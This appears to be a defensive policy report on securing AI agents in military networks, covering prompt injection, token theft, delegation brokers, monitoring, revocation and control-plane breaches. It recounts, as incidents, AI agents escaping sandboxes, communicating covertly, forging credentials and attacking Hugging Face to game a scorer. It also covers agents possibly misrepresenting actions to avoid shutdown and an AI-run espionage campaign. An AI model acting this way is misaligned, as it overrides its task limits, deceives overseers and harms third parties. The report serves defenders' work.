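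*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can try to detect attacks, mark which text is data, or train models to give more weight to real instructions. The NCSC says all of these are attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that inherently lacks one. The Record gives the example of a hiring system that reads a CV containing a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

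The Record reports that the usual remedies for a confused deputy don't apply to language models, which is true of remedies that depend on the deputy keeping its authorities apart. Tymshare's engineers could change the compiler to use the user's authority for one file and its own for another, but nobody can reliably make the same change inside a language model. Limits outside the model still help, because a reader agent without permission to send email can't send any, even if a message fools it.

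These limits don't prevent misuse of a permission the agent needs for its work, such as permission to correct stock records. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, an NCSC official advises organizations to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model. For the department, this advice would matter most for agents whose permitted actions are hard to undo.

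### The Drift token theft

An attacker who steals an agent's token doesn't need to trick the agent. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens from Drift, Salesloft's sales chat agent, to get into customer databases at Salesforce, a cloud software provider. According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had accessed its development platform between March and June and had stolen the tokens.

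*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's investigation of attackers who exported large volumes of data from many companies' databases from August 8 to at least August 18. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. A company that delegated access to Drift, a chat agent, could therefore expose systems that Drift never had permission to use. The attackers deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived.

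On August 9, the attackers used tokens for a related product, Drift Email, to access email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The delegation covered only the accounts that someone had connected to Drift, so the attackers could not reach the rest of each company's email.

On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. CyberScoop quoted Austin Larsen of Google as saying that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". That figure counts organizations the theft exposed, whether or not they were confirmed as victims.

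If the attackers took the tokens by the end of June, their access still worked at least five weeks later. Short-lived tokens might have expired by then, unless the attackers had also taken the means to renew them. A token tied to a private key held by Drift would have been useless to someone who had copied only the token.

### What agent software does by default

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined whether common tools for building agents control delegation. They assumed that an attacker fully controls the model's output and considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions beyond its task, and a compromised sub-agent with too much authority. They listed eight requirements for a safe system, such as narrowing authority at each handoff and making decisions outside the model.

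LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits, met none of the eight by default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, met some of them. It ties each token to one server and supports short-lived tokens, but it doesn't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, using a scripted agent. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the specification for MCP. None of the three toolkits claims to be an authorization system, so a developer who uses one has to add these controls separately.

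Developers often leave out even the protections that MCP offers. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet that found more than 40% let anyone use their tools without authentication. The survey tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and all of them had at least one authentication flaw.

They then built a broker, a program that sits between agents and tools. It issues a narrower, short-lived token at each handoff, ties the token to the receiving agent's workload identity, and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 without it.

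The large gap follows mostly from the setup. Without the broker, every agent held a credential for the whole simulated environment, while with it, each sub-agent held a token for its own subtask, and the subtasks averaged 1.5 actions. The test confirms that the broker enforces the limits it receives, but not that a real planning agent would divide its work into such narrow subtasks.

The broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and resisted 11 attacks on its design. As the researchers expected, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. They also report that the broker blocked their confused deputy attack. But it checks whether an action falls within the token's scope, so it would presumably allow a harmful use of a permitted action.

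### Limits on combinations of actions

Muruaga measured how much harm remains within an agent's scope. In *Bounded Agents*, a signed record of the session travels with the task from agent to agent. Before each action, a decision point checks the following:

- the agent's identity
- its scope, its remaining budget and any forbidden combination with earlier actions
- whether the request belongs to this task
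- whether a high-impact action has approval
- whether the log is available
- whether the action fits the task the user declared

The budget limits things like the number of handoffs and irreversible actions. Each agent gets only what earlier agents in the chain have not used. If a task allows three irreversible actions and the planning agent has taken two, the tracing agent can take only one.

The rule on combinations applies to what the agents have done in the session. An agent might have permission both to read confidential files and to send outside email, but once it has read such a file, the decision point blocks the email. Noyan suggested this kind of rule but did not test it. In Muruaga's system, the user can make an exception in advance for a task that needs both actions.

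The system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data in InjecAgent, a public set of test attacks. But 60.4% of the 510 attacks that cause harm directly still got through, because each needed only one action that the agent had permission to take. The defense against theft needs a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded.

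A second test used AgentDojo, as the Progent and AgentCap studies did. To simulate a model under an attacker's control, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one.

| Type of attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75% to 100%, depending on the test | 0% |
| Deleting files or other destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
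| Changing calendars, payments and similar records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user's task. For example, if the user had asked for a calendar entry, the system couldn't distinguish that entry from the attacker's. A false correction to a stock record would pose the same problem. The other four succeeded because the list of forbidden combinations lacked a pair.

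With the protection on, agents completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, and 13.9 points fewer when the system refused those actions outright. Attackers could get around the rule on combinations by reading a file in one session and sending it in another, because the system keeps no memory between sessions.

Most of these tests involve one agent and its tools, so they provide little evidence about delegation. Muruaga tested delegation in 99 scenarios with two to eight handoffs, and all gave the expected result. The system's developer wrote the scenarios, so they are closer to a check that the code follows its design than to a test against an independent attacker.

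### Compromise further up the chain

A narrow token can become dangerous after its issue. If an attacker takes over the planning agent at noon, the tracing agent may still hold a valid token for a subtask it received at eleven. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose a version of zero trust that takes the condition of the whole chain into account. They separate the authority an agent received, D, from the authority it can use at a given time, E(t), with the rule:

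```
E(t) ⊆ D
```

At each request, the decision point checks for security warnings about the agents in the chain of delegation. The owner's policy determines which warnings matter for which actions. An agent's usable authority can therefore fall without any change to its token, and can later recover, but it can never exceed the original grant. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has permission to read and write. After a warning about an agent two steps above it, it can still read but not write. The decision point also refuses the write if the information about the higher agent is missing or out of date.

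Warnings can also travel up the chain. If the reader agent processes a message with a planted instruction and a monitor detects it, the decision point can reassess what the planning agent does with the reader's results. It could block the false stock correction without affecting the planning agent's unrelated tasks. This addresses the problem that narrowing does not solve, where a powerful agent acts on bad information from a weak one.

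A system that relied only on the history inside an OAuth token would have trouble doing this, since the token exchange standard excludes earlier actors from access decisions. Khan and Syed instead assume that trusted records of every delegation exist outside the tokens. They also assume that another system detects the compromise and reports it in time. If nobody notices the planted instruction, the planning agent keeps its authority. Too many false warnings would stop legitimate work.

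### Running code and government trials

The three proposals are at different stages of development:

| Proposal | Running code | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Broker by Dantuluri and Sundi | Yes, about 160 lines of Python, not released | Simulated attacks with no live AI model |
| *Bounded Agents* by Muruaga | Yes, public | Public benchmarks, partly with live models, and the developer's own scenarios |
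| *Agent-ZTA* by Khan and Syed | No | Logical arguments and worked examples |

None of the three papers reports a trial on a government network. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They say the product is in production use, but their attack results come only from the small demonstration broker. Muruaga's evidence is easier to check because other researchers can run the code, but it also comes from synthetic tests.

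Both working systems are fast in the laboratory. The broker issues a new token in about 5 microseconds, and Muruaga's full set of checks nearly always takes less than 250 microseconds. These times exclude calls to other systems over a network. DISA's identity services are slow, so a planning agent with a dozen helpers might face a dozen delays, one for each handoff.

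## How misuse is noticed and access is withdrawn

The checks described so far take place before an agent acts. If an agent with valid credentials starts to do harm, something has to detect it and withdraw the agent's access. The *Agent-ZTA* proposal reduces a compromised agent's authority only after another system has detected the compromise. To detect misuse, the Defense Department relies on logs and software that looks for unusual behavior, and much of that software uses signals that describe people.

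### Continuous verification

Under *continuous verification*, a network keeps checking users after they log in. The NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) applies this to every person, non-person entity (NPE) and application. For people, these checks include clearance, citizenship and training, which the DoW CIO's workflow guide requires systems to re-evaluate throughout the session without relying on stored copies. If a security office suspends an officer's clearance at noon, she should lose access that afternoon even though her morning login was valid.

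An agent has no such record, so most of the warning has to come from its behavior. In *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, Kovalsky argues that current checks miss much of this behavior because an agent authenticates once, then calls tools for the rest of the session without producing the kind of signal that triggers another check. As a vendor, he stands to gain from this argument, but it fits the department's target level, which requires repeat authentication only at intervals.

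### Logs, baselines and risk scores

The NSA's *Visibility and Analytics Pillar* describes how a component should collect evidence of misuse. Networks, applications, devices and databases record events in a common format, with fields such as time, source and severity. A central system collects these records, and analysts in a security operations center investigate the alerts it produces.

Too many log entries can overwhelm the central system, so the NSA suggests filtering them. Its example filter forwards failed logins, new privileges and firewall denials, but not routine successful logins. A component that copied this filter might learn little about a misused agent, because most of the agent's requests would succeed.

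According to TechInformed, the Five Eyes guidance on agents tells operators to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory use, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, and to log changes to identities and privileges. ASD's ACSC warns that an agent may misrepresent what it did to avoid being shut down, so the agent's own account of its reasoning is the least reliable of these records. Investigators should give more weight to entries from enforcement points and databases, which the agent doesn't write.

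FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency bulletin in which 44% of surveyed organizations had minimal or no visibility into what their AI agents were doing.

Software for *user and entity behavior analytics* turns logs into a *baseline*, a statistical description of what is normal for an account. A simple version counts the records an account opens per hour and measures how far each new hour is from the average:

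```
deviation = (today's count − average count) / standard deviation
```

Suppose a clerk opens an average of 40 records an hour, with a standard deviation of 8. If her account opens 90 in one hour, that is (90 − 40) / 8 = 6.25 standard deviations above her average, which is extremely unusual. An agent that does varied work might also average 40 records an hour, but with a standard deviation of 60. For that agent, 90 records is only 0.83 standard deviations above average, which would not trigger an alarm at any sensible threshold.

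The software combines such measurements into a risk score. In one of the NSA's examples, an account opens an unusually large number of sensitive files in a short time. The software assigns a high score based on this activity, the device's location and the application in use, and triggers the account's isolation. Analysts investigate the incident and use what they learn to adjust the baseline.

The NSA recommends baselines for non-person entities as well as people, and schedules this work for Phase Two, within the target level. However, its manuals are not mandatory, and the question it uses to assess a component's readiness for this activity covers only people. A component could therefore answer satisfactorily without having built a baseline for any of its agents.

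### The Navy's pilot

Biometric Update's *Navy leverages AI to fortify zero trust authentication* describes a pilot program in which AI models learn where and at what time of day a user logs in, on which device, and how often they use the Navy's systems. David Voelker, who leads the Navy's zero trust work, compared a daily 8 a.m. login from a known device with a 2 p.m. attempt from an unfamiliar one. In the second case, the system could limit access, ask for more proof of identity or alert the security staff rather than reject the login outright.

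*Navy's David Voelker Says AI Can Enhance Zero Trust Authentication* (Collins, 2025) gives another example from the same interview, that of a finance employee who tries to enter the engineering part of the network. The system might prompt the employee to log in again, or a security officer might call the employee or their supervisor. Collins presents all this as something Voelker wants the Navy to adopt, whereas Biometric Update reports that the pilot has begun. Neither article gives detection rates or false alarm rates.

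Most of these signals would reveal little about an agent. The supply agent from the earlier examples may work at 2 a.m. because that is when a shipment arrives. A cloud platform may start it on a different server each day. It has no supervisor who can say whether it meant to open a file. If it is following a planted instruction, it will still pass a second login.

A component could instead monitor properties that agents do have. The right-hand column below lists possible substitutes, which the Navy has not said it is testing.

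| Signal for a person | Problem with an agent | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | It may run at any hour | Whether the request belongs to an open task that has not passed its deadline |
| Login location | The platform may move it between servers | Whether it runs on an approved platform |
| Familiar device | Each copy may be new | Whether the model and instructions match the approved versions |
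| Frequency of use | It works in bursts | The request rate for that type of task |
| Usual files and systems | They change with the task | Whether the resource fits the task description |
| Second login or phone call | It still holds its key after a compromise | Approval from the sponsor |

A baseline also requires past records, and an agent copy that runs for an hour has almost none. The component could pool the records of every copy that runs the same model, instructions and type of task. It would have to start a new baseline when an engineer replaces the model, because the new model may reach the same result through different steps. The NSA advises training detection software on data from a healthy environment. If the department updates its models within 30 days of each public release, as it intends, a component may often have only a few weeks of such data on the current model.

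An agent with a narrow job can be easier to monitor than a person. An agent that only corrects depot codes should never open a personnel file, whereas an officer might have good reasons to do so. Behavior analytics is therefore likely to work best for repetitive agents and worst for open-ended ones, which most need monitoring. Repetitive agents are also the ones for which a component can write tight access rules.

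### False alarms

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose the department runs a million agent sessions a day and 10 of them involve misuse. Its software detects 99% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones:

```
true alarms  = 10 × 0.99        ≈ 10
false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001  ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are real = 10 / 1,010 ≈ 1%
```

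Analysts would have to check about a hundred alarms to find each real case. ECS Federal's analysts used to handle more than 2,500 alerts a month each. At that pace, 12 people could handle these alarms, but each person would have less than four minutes per alarm, which is hardly enough to find out why an agent opened an unfamiliar database.

Improving the detection rate would barely change the share of alarms that are real, because there are only 10 bad sessions to find. Lowering the false alarm rate would change it far more. If that rate fell to 0.001%, there would be about 10 false alarms a day, and half of all alarms would be real.

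A second check can have a similar effect. If it confirmed 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, about nine true alarms and 10 false ones would remain. This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated. But a legitimate, unusual task might set off both by involving an unfamiliar database and a high request rate.

These figures are illustrative. A false alarm rate of 0.1% may be too low for agents that change their steps with each task. If only one session a day involved misuse, the share of alarms that are real would fall to about one in a thousand.

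### The tempo of an AI-run intrusion

Agents act quickly, so they can do more harm while a slow investigation runs. The best-known evidence is *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), which reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organizations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

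According to Anthropic, AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from exploration to attack. The report gives two timed examples:

| Stage | Work by the AI | Work by the human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

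At its peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first published a rate of thousands per second and corrected it the next day. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that security specialists were skeptical of the claim about how much of the work AI did. Anthropic is the main source for all of these figures and has a commercial interest in how capable its models appear. The request rate is easier to accept than the figure for AI's share of the work, because Anthropic could count requests on its own servers but had to judge how the work was divided.

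The AI's output sometimes listed credentials that did not work, and the operators had to verify its results. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity. It spent the next ten days working out the campaign's full extent and banned accounts as it identified them.

According to Anthropic's report, the AI used in the campaign had to find weaknesses in its targets and collect credentials from their systems. The report therefore does not support Kovalsky's use of the campaign as an example of an agent with more access than its task required. The need to find a way in also helps explain why each stage took hours despite the high request rate. A defense agent that already has access to a database could begin changing records immediately, so defenders would have less time to respond.

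### The cost of delay

The number of requests an agent can make before it loses access depends on its speed and on three delays:

```
requests before cutoff = request rate × (time to notice

+ time to decide

+ time to enforce)
```

At five requests a second, which is in line with the rate Anthropic reported, the results are:

| Total delay | Requests |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 3,000 |
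| 1 hour | 18,000 |
| 24 hours | 432,000 |

If access is withdrawn after a ten-minute delay, an agent could alter every record at a small depot in that time, while a clerk who makes one request a minute could make only ten requests.

The 24-hour row gives the DoW CIO's deadline for disabling a departed user's account, which belongs to the leaver stage and is not a target for responding to attacks. A component that retires agents through the same process could leave a forgotten credential usable for the full 24 hours.

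Limiting how fast an agent can act reduces the damage as much as responding faster does. A cap of one change every ten seconds would allow 60 changes in ten minutes instead of 3,000, and many supply tasks would not suffer. A cap doesn't help much when a single request can do the harm, such as an email with a secret file attached.

### Withdrawing access

An agent may hold access in several forms, so withdrawing it takes several steps:

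1. An administrator or an automatic rule suspends the agent's identity, which blocks new logins.
2. The authorization server stops issuing and renewing tokens for the agent and for any helpers using its authority.
3. The enforcement points close the agent's open sessions and reject the tokens it still holds.
4. The operator stops the program itself.

Components can easily miss a revocation. Many systems check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires, as does a revoked certificate if its revocation status isn't checked. These systems could instead ask the issuer about every request, or the issuer could notify each enforcement point when it revokes a token. Both methods need a working connection between the issuer and the system checking the token.

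Short-lived tokens limit the damage when no revocation notice arrives. If a token lasts 15 minutes and the server refuses to renew it, an agent making five requests a second can make at most 4,500 more. On average it would make half as many, because an alarm is equally likely to come at any point in the token's life.

Even shorter token lifetimes increase the load on the identity system. If 10,000 agents run all day and renew their tokens every 15 minutes, the system must handle 960,000 renewals a day. With one-minute tokens, it must handle 14.4 million. DISA's identity services already have severe delays, so a component would probably do better to combine moderately short-lived tokens with direct revocation notices.

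Responders must also find any access the agent created. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, the AI added a new user account as a way back in. Suspending the identity it first used would have left that account open. Anthropic also found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusion. Defense networks should therefore log which agent created each account, token and helper, so that administrators can suspend them together.

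### The cost of cutting off the wrong agent

Automatic cutoff removes most of the human delay, but it also acts on false alarms. In the earlier calculation, it would interrupt about 1,000 legitimate sessions a day to stop 10 bad ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an interruption costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that an immediate cutoff prevents compared with waiting for a person, and *C* the cost of interrupting a legitimate agent. Cutting off the agent at once is worthwhile if:

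```
p × H > (1 − p) × C
```

When only 1% of alarms are real, an interruption is worthwhile only if the harm it could prevent is about 100 times the harm it causes. With the second check, the harm prevented needs to be only slightly greater than the harm caused.

Pausing the supply agent might delay its work by a few minutes, while a burst of false corrections could send hundreds of shipments to the wrong depots. Automatic cutoff makes sense there even if most alarms are false. It is riskier for an agent that schedules resupply flights during an operation, because a false alarm might leave a unit without ammunition. The component would then need better evidence before a cutoff, or a human team ready to take over the schedule.

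Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause damage too. If the agent has subtracted a pump from one depot's stock but not yet added it to another's, the pump disappears from the records. Database designers prevent this with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. An agent that works across several databases may not have that protection, so its owner has to plan how to finish or reverse a partial task.

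Less drastic responses do less harm if they turn out to be mistaken. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion article, proposes reducing or revoking an agent's privileges when its behavior changes materially. For example, an enforcement point could let the supply agent keep reading stock records but block its corrections and outgoing messages until someone has reviewed the alarm.

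### Proposals for faster response

Military officials broadly agree that people cannot do all this by hand. Adm. Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in August that his command needed to know of a compromise "in minutes and not months", according to Breaking Defense. He wants networks that increasingly respond automatically. At an event in December, Alex Hornberger, a technical director at DISA, said the government had "tried to people our way out of problems" by hiring more staff to read logs. He wants to automate routine security work so staff can focus on new threats, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats*.

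Several vendors are promoting products or designs for this purpose. Nitin Pillai, chief technology officer of the security company Appgate, said at the same event that manual response may be too slow to prevent data theft. According to MeriTalk, Appgate is developing an automatic *kill switch* that would detect when an agent departs from its normal behavior and quarantine it. The article gives no test results. The switch would need a good baseline, so it would face the same false alarm problem as other behavior analytics. Appgate would keep people involved for mission-critical systems to avoid needless shutdowns.

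John Sahlin, a vice president at the contractor GDIT, proposed "zero persistent anything", meaning agents get only temporary, conditional permissions for particular tasks. This would leave less access to withdraw in an emergency. Felipe Fernandez of the security vendor Fortinet Federal recommended a gateway outside the agent that monitors its communications and can interrupt them, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026).

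Civilian officials at the October event where Fernandez spoke disagreed about how involved people should be. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies had enough staff to involve a person at every step, and preferred restricted privileges with continuous monitoring. At the December event, Chris Cardran, an adviser at Splunk, which sells monitoring software, supported human oversight because an automated response can itself damage a network.

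The delay calculation supports Rojas on the first response, at least where an interruption would do little harm. Software could pause an agent within seconds, and a person could then decide whether to restore its access. That leaves the decision that needs context to a person without letting a misused agent continue for ten minutes.

Australian Signals Directorate (2026) guidance suggests live monitoring and mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents, but a component has to test its mechanism to know whether it works. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organization orders an agent to stop, then verifies that it is doing nothing and can no longer reach any system. An agent's reply that it has stopped would not be sufficient proof, because the software around the model determines whether its tools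 still work.

The article recommends running the drill on groups of agents as well, citing the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages through an unauthorized board, and about 700 joined the attack. In a defense drill, testers could suspend the planning agent while its helpers are still working, then try every token in the group against the databases those agents use.

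## Attacks on the software that enforces access

Limiting or withdrawing an agent's access works only if the software that enforces those decisions behaves as its administrators intended. Policy decision points and enforcement points are programs with their own bugs and administrator accounts. An intruder who controls them, or an agent that bypasses them, doesn't have to satisfy any access rule.

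The damage depends on which component the attacker controls. The most valuable to an attacker is usually the *control plane*, the management layer that administrators use to configure a cloud platform, its accounts and its permissions.

| Component under the attacker's control | What the attacker can do | What the logs may show |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement point | Let requests through without asking the decision point | No decision, although the database may log the access |
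| Decision point | Approve any request that comes to it | Approvals that look normal |
| Credential issuer | Create valid credentials in any name | Logins by real or invented identities |
| Control plane | Change permissions, accounts and network rules, or turn off logging | Changes by an administrator, or nothing |

NIST's model reserves a separate channel for the decision point's instructions, which makes it harder for an ordinary user to send commands to an enforcement point. But a flaw in any program that can reach both this channel and the users' data may connect the two.

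### The Cloud One breach

Reuters reported on November 27 that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform (Stone and Satter, 2026, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*). Cloud One combines services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Alphabet. According to the Reuters text in Global News' *U.S. Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform targeted in hack*, it runs scores of applications for pay, personnel, logistics and maintenance. It also hosts Cloud-Based Command and Control, which brings together air defense radar and other data from across North America, and a system that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 Air Force locations.

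One source told Reuters that the intruders used a software vulnerability to reach the control plane. The source compared the control plane to a universal remote, because someone with access to it could in theory check the status of military aircraft or track spare parts.

Three anonymous sources told Reuters about the breach, but only one of them made this claim about the control plane. Reuters could not establish who the hackers were, which vulnerability they used, how far they got or whether they stole any data. It does not report that they reached the command-and-control system. The Air Force declined to discuss the security of specific systems. There is no public evidence that an AI agent took part.

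*US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) notes that the Defense Department has not confirmed the attack. Ryan McArthur, an official in the chief information officer's office, told Bernstein that the reporting relied on leaked information and that officials were "actively working through their issues". Reuters' sources put the discovery about a month before the report, while Bernstein says only that it came earlier in the year.

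According to other sources, the Air Force then paused moves of back-office applications to Cloud One and blocked updates to applications already there, so personnel couldn't install fixes just as software companies disclosed a new batch of serious vulnerabilities. Another source said some users lost their administrator rights. Hackers' access to a shared control plane can therefore cause disruption even if they do nothing with it, because precautions on the platform affect applications that may have no problem of their own.

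*Cloud One*, a 2023 FedScoop commentary by the platform's leaders, puts the number of applications on the platform at about 100 and argues that they would be less secure without it. That is plausible, since a small team that manages one application may not have the staff to secure its own servers. But these applications also depend on the same control plane. If AI agents ran on such a platform, an intruder in the control plane could widen their permissions or create new agents with valid identities, and the agents' later requests would pass every check.

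### Kindervag's view of failure

Cloud One has a zero trust design, so the reported breach may mean that the design failed or that the Air Force applied it badly. John Kindervag, who coined the term "zero trust", told Bernstein, speaking generally and not about Cloud One, that when such a system fails, "it's a policy failure in some part of the process". He also said many people, especially in government, treat zero trust as a checklist when it is a strategy. The Defense Department measures its progress on zero trust largely by counting completed activities.

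His view is useful because it prompts a component to check which programs and accounts can reach the control plane. If the Cloud One intruders got there through a flaw in one program, some rule probably allowed that traffic. A stricter rule might have limited the flaw's effects.

But a correct policy can still fail if the software doesn't enforce it. For example, a rule may require a valid signature on every administrator's credential, but the program that checks signatures may accept a forged one. Fixing this means changing the program rather than the rule. If such a flaw also counts as a policy failure, the term covers nearly every breach, and no breach could be evidence against zero trust. Kindervag also has a commercial interest, as chief evangelist at Illumio, which sells software for dividing up networks.

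### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

A signature check failed in this way at OpenAI in June 2026, and the attackers were the company's own AI agents. The failure was one of a series of events that led to the July intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarizes the company's investigation. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

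OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers meant to limit what they could reach. The agents had no direct internet access and no permission to communicate with one another. Some tasks required installing programs, so the agents could use an internal store of software packages, which had its own internet connection for downloading them.

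OpenAI's summary and the longer technical report from OpenAI give roughly this sequence:

1. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in the package store. By May 26, some had reached the internet through a flaw in the store.
2. On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the store after it accepted a forged credential. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test.
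3. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known route to administrator access and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.
4. On July 8, agents reached the internet again by a new route.
5. Between July 10 and July 13, agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials on the public internet. They used these and further software flaws to run commands on 41 of the company's production servers. They also obtained administrator-level access to connected systems and downloaded four private code repositories.
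6. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to a computing cluster inside OpenAI. An alert that day led to an investigation, and OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach on July 20.

METR counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorized message board, out of tens of thousands in the tests. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. No person chose the target, unlike in the GTG-1002 campaign. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and gave its goal as a reason to continue.

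OpenAI emphasizes the agents' attempts to find solutions to the tests online, while METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test and had no apparent aim of harming Hugging Face. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

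METR's counts are strong evidence of the scale, but the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, and their data left out a small fraction of the activity. They also did not verify OpenAI's report. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

### Which boundaries failed and which held

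Several different controls failed, and each would need a different repair.

| Boundary | What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between agents | Agents left messages in a store that they all shared | Permissions too broad |
| Block on internet access | Agents sent requests through the store, which had its own connection | Software flaws and an indirect path |
| Administrator access to the store | The store accepted a forged credential in June, and agents took its signing key in July | Flaws in the software that issues credentials |
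| Hugging Face logins | Agents used real users' exposed credentials | Valid credentials in the wrong hands |
| Limits inside Hugging Face | Agents ran commands on one server and collected credentials for others | Software flaws, then excess access |
| Scope of the task | Agents attacked companies that had nothing to do with the test | Disregard of the task's limits |

Kindervag's explanation fits the first row well. OpenAI gave many agents the same credential for the package store, and the agents at first used it to exchange messages without exploiting any flaw. The forged credential in June is a counterexample, because the store was supposed to reject it.

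The stolen signing key did the most to make access hard to revoke, because an attacker who can still issue credentials can replace a revoked one. On July 19, agents from another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. During the cleanup, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.

Agents also changed the network boundary itself by setting up new entry points that could have exposed part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI now says that workloads must not be able to change their own network boundaries.

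Some controls held. When one agent tried to use a single server's credential to read a wider set of secrets at Hugging Face, the system denied the request. OpenAI's network controls blocked another agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, although the agent then found an indirect route. Agents took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, but Modal says its platform and the isolation between customers remained intact. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

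After the repairs of July 5 and 6, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed, but agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after the store came online. OpenAI had fixed the known flaws, but isolated agents still shared a service that had its own path to the internet, which was what had made those flaws dangerous.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. An internal team had seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to the July outage did not understand their significance. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though this is easier to claim after the incident. The June alert suggests that staff need clear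 instructions to stop a test as well as monitoring.

### Simulated network takeovers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how well these models can attack a simulated corporate network. Its exercise, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from initial exploration to full control of the network, and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

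Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a result of 2 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News*, a weaker secondhand source, reports that a later Mythos result was 6 in 10 and that Mythos completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in about 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The scores show that a complete takeover is possible, but they don't reliably rank the models.

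An attacker may also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

```
chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

At a 30% success rate, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one takeover and ten give 97%. The formula assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences. Alert defenders could lock the attacker out and fix the weakness after the first failure.

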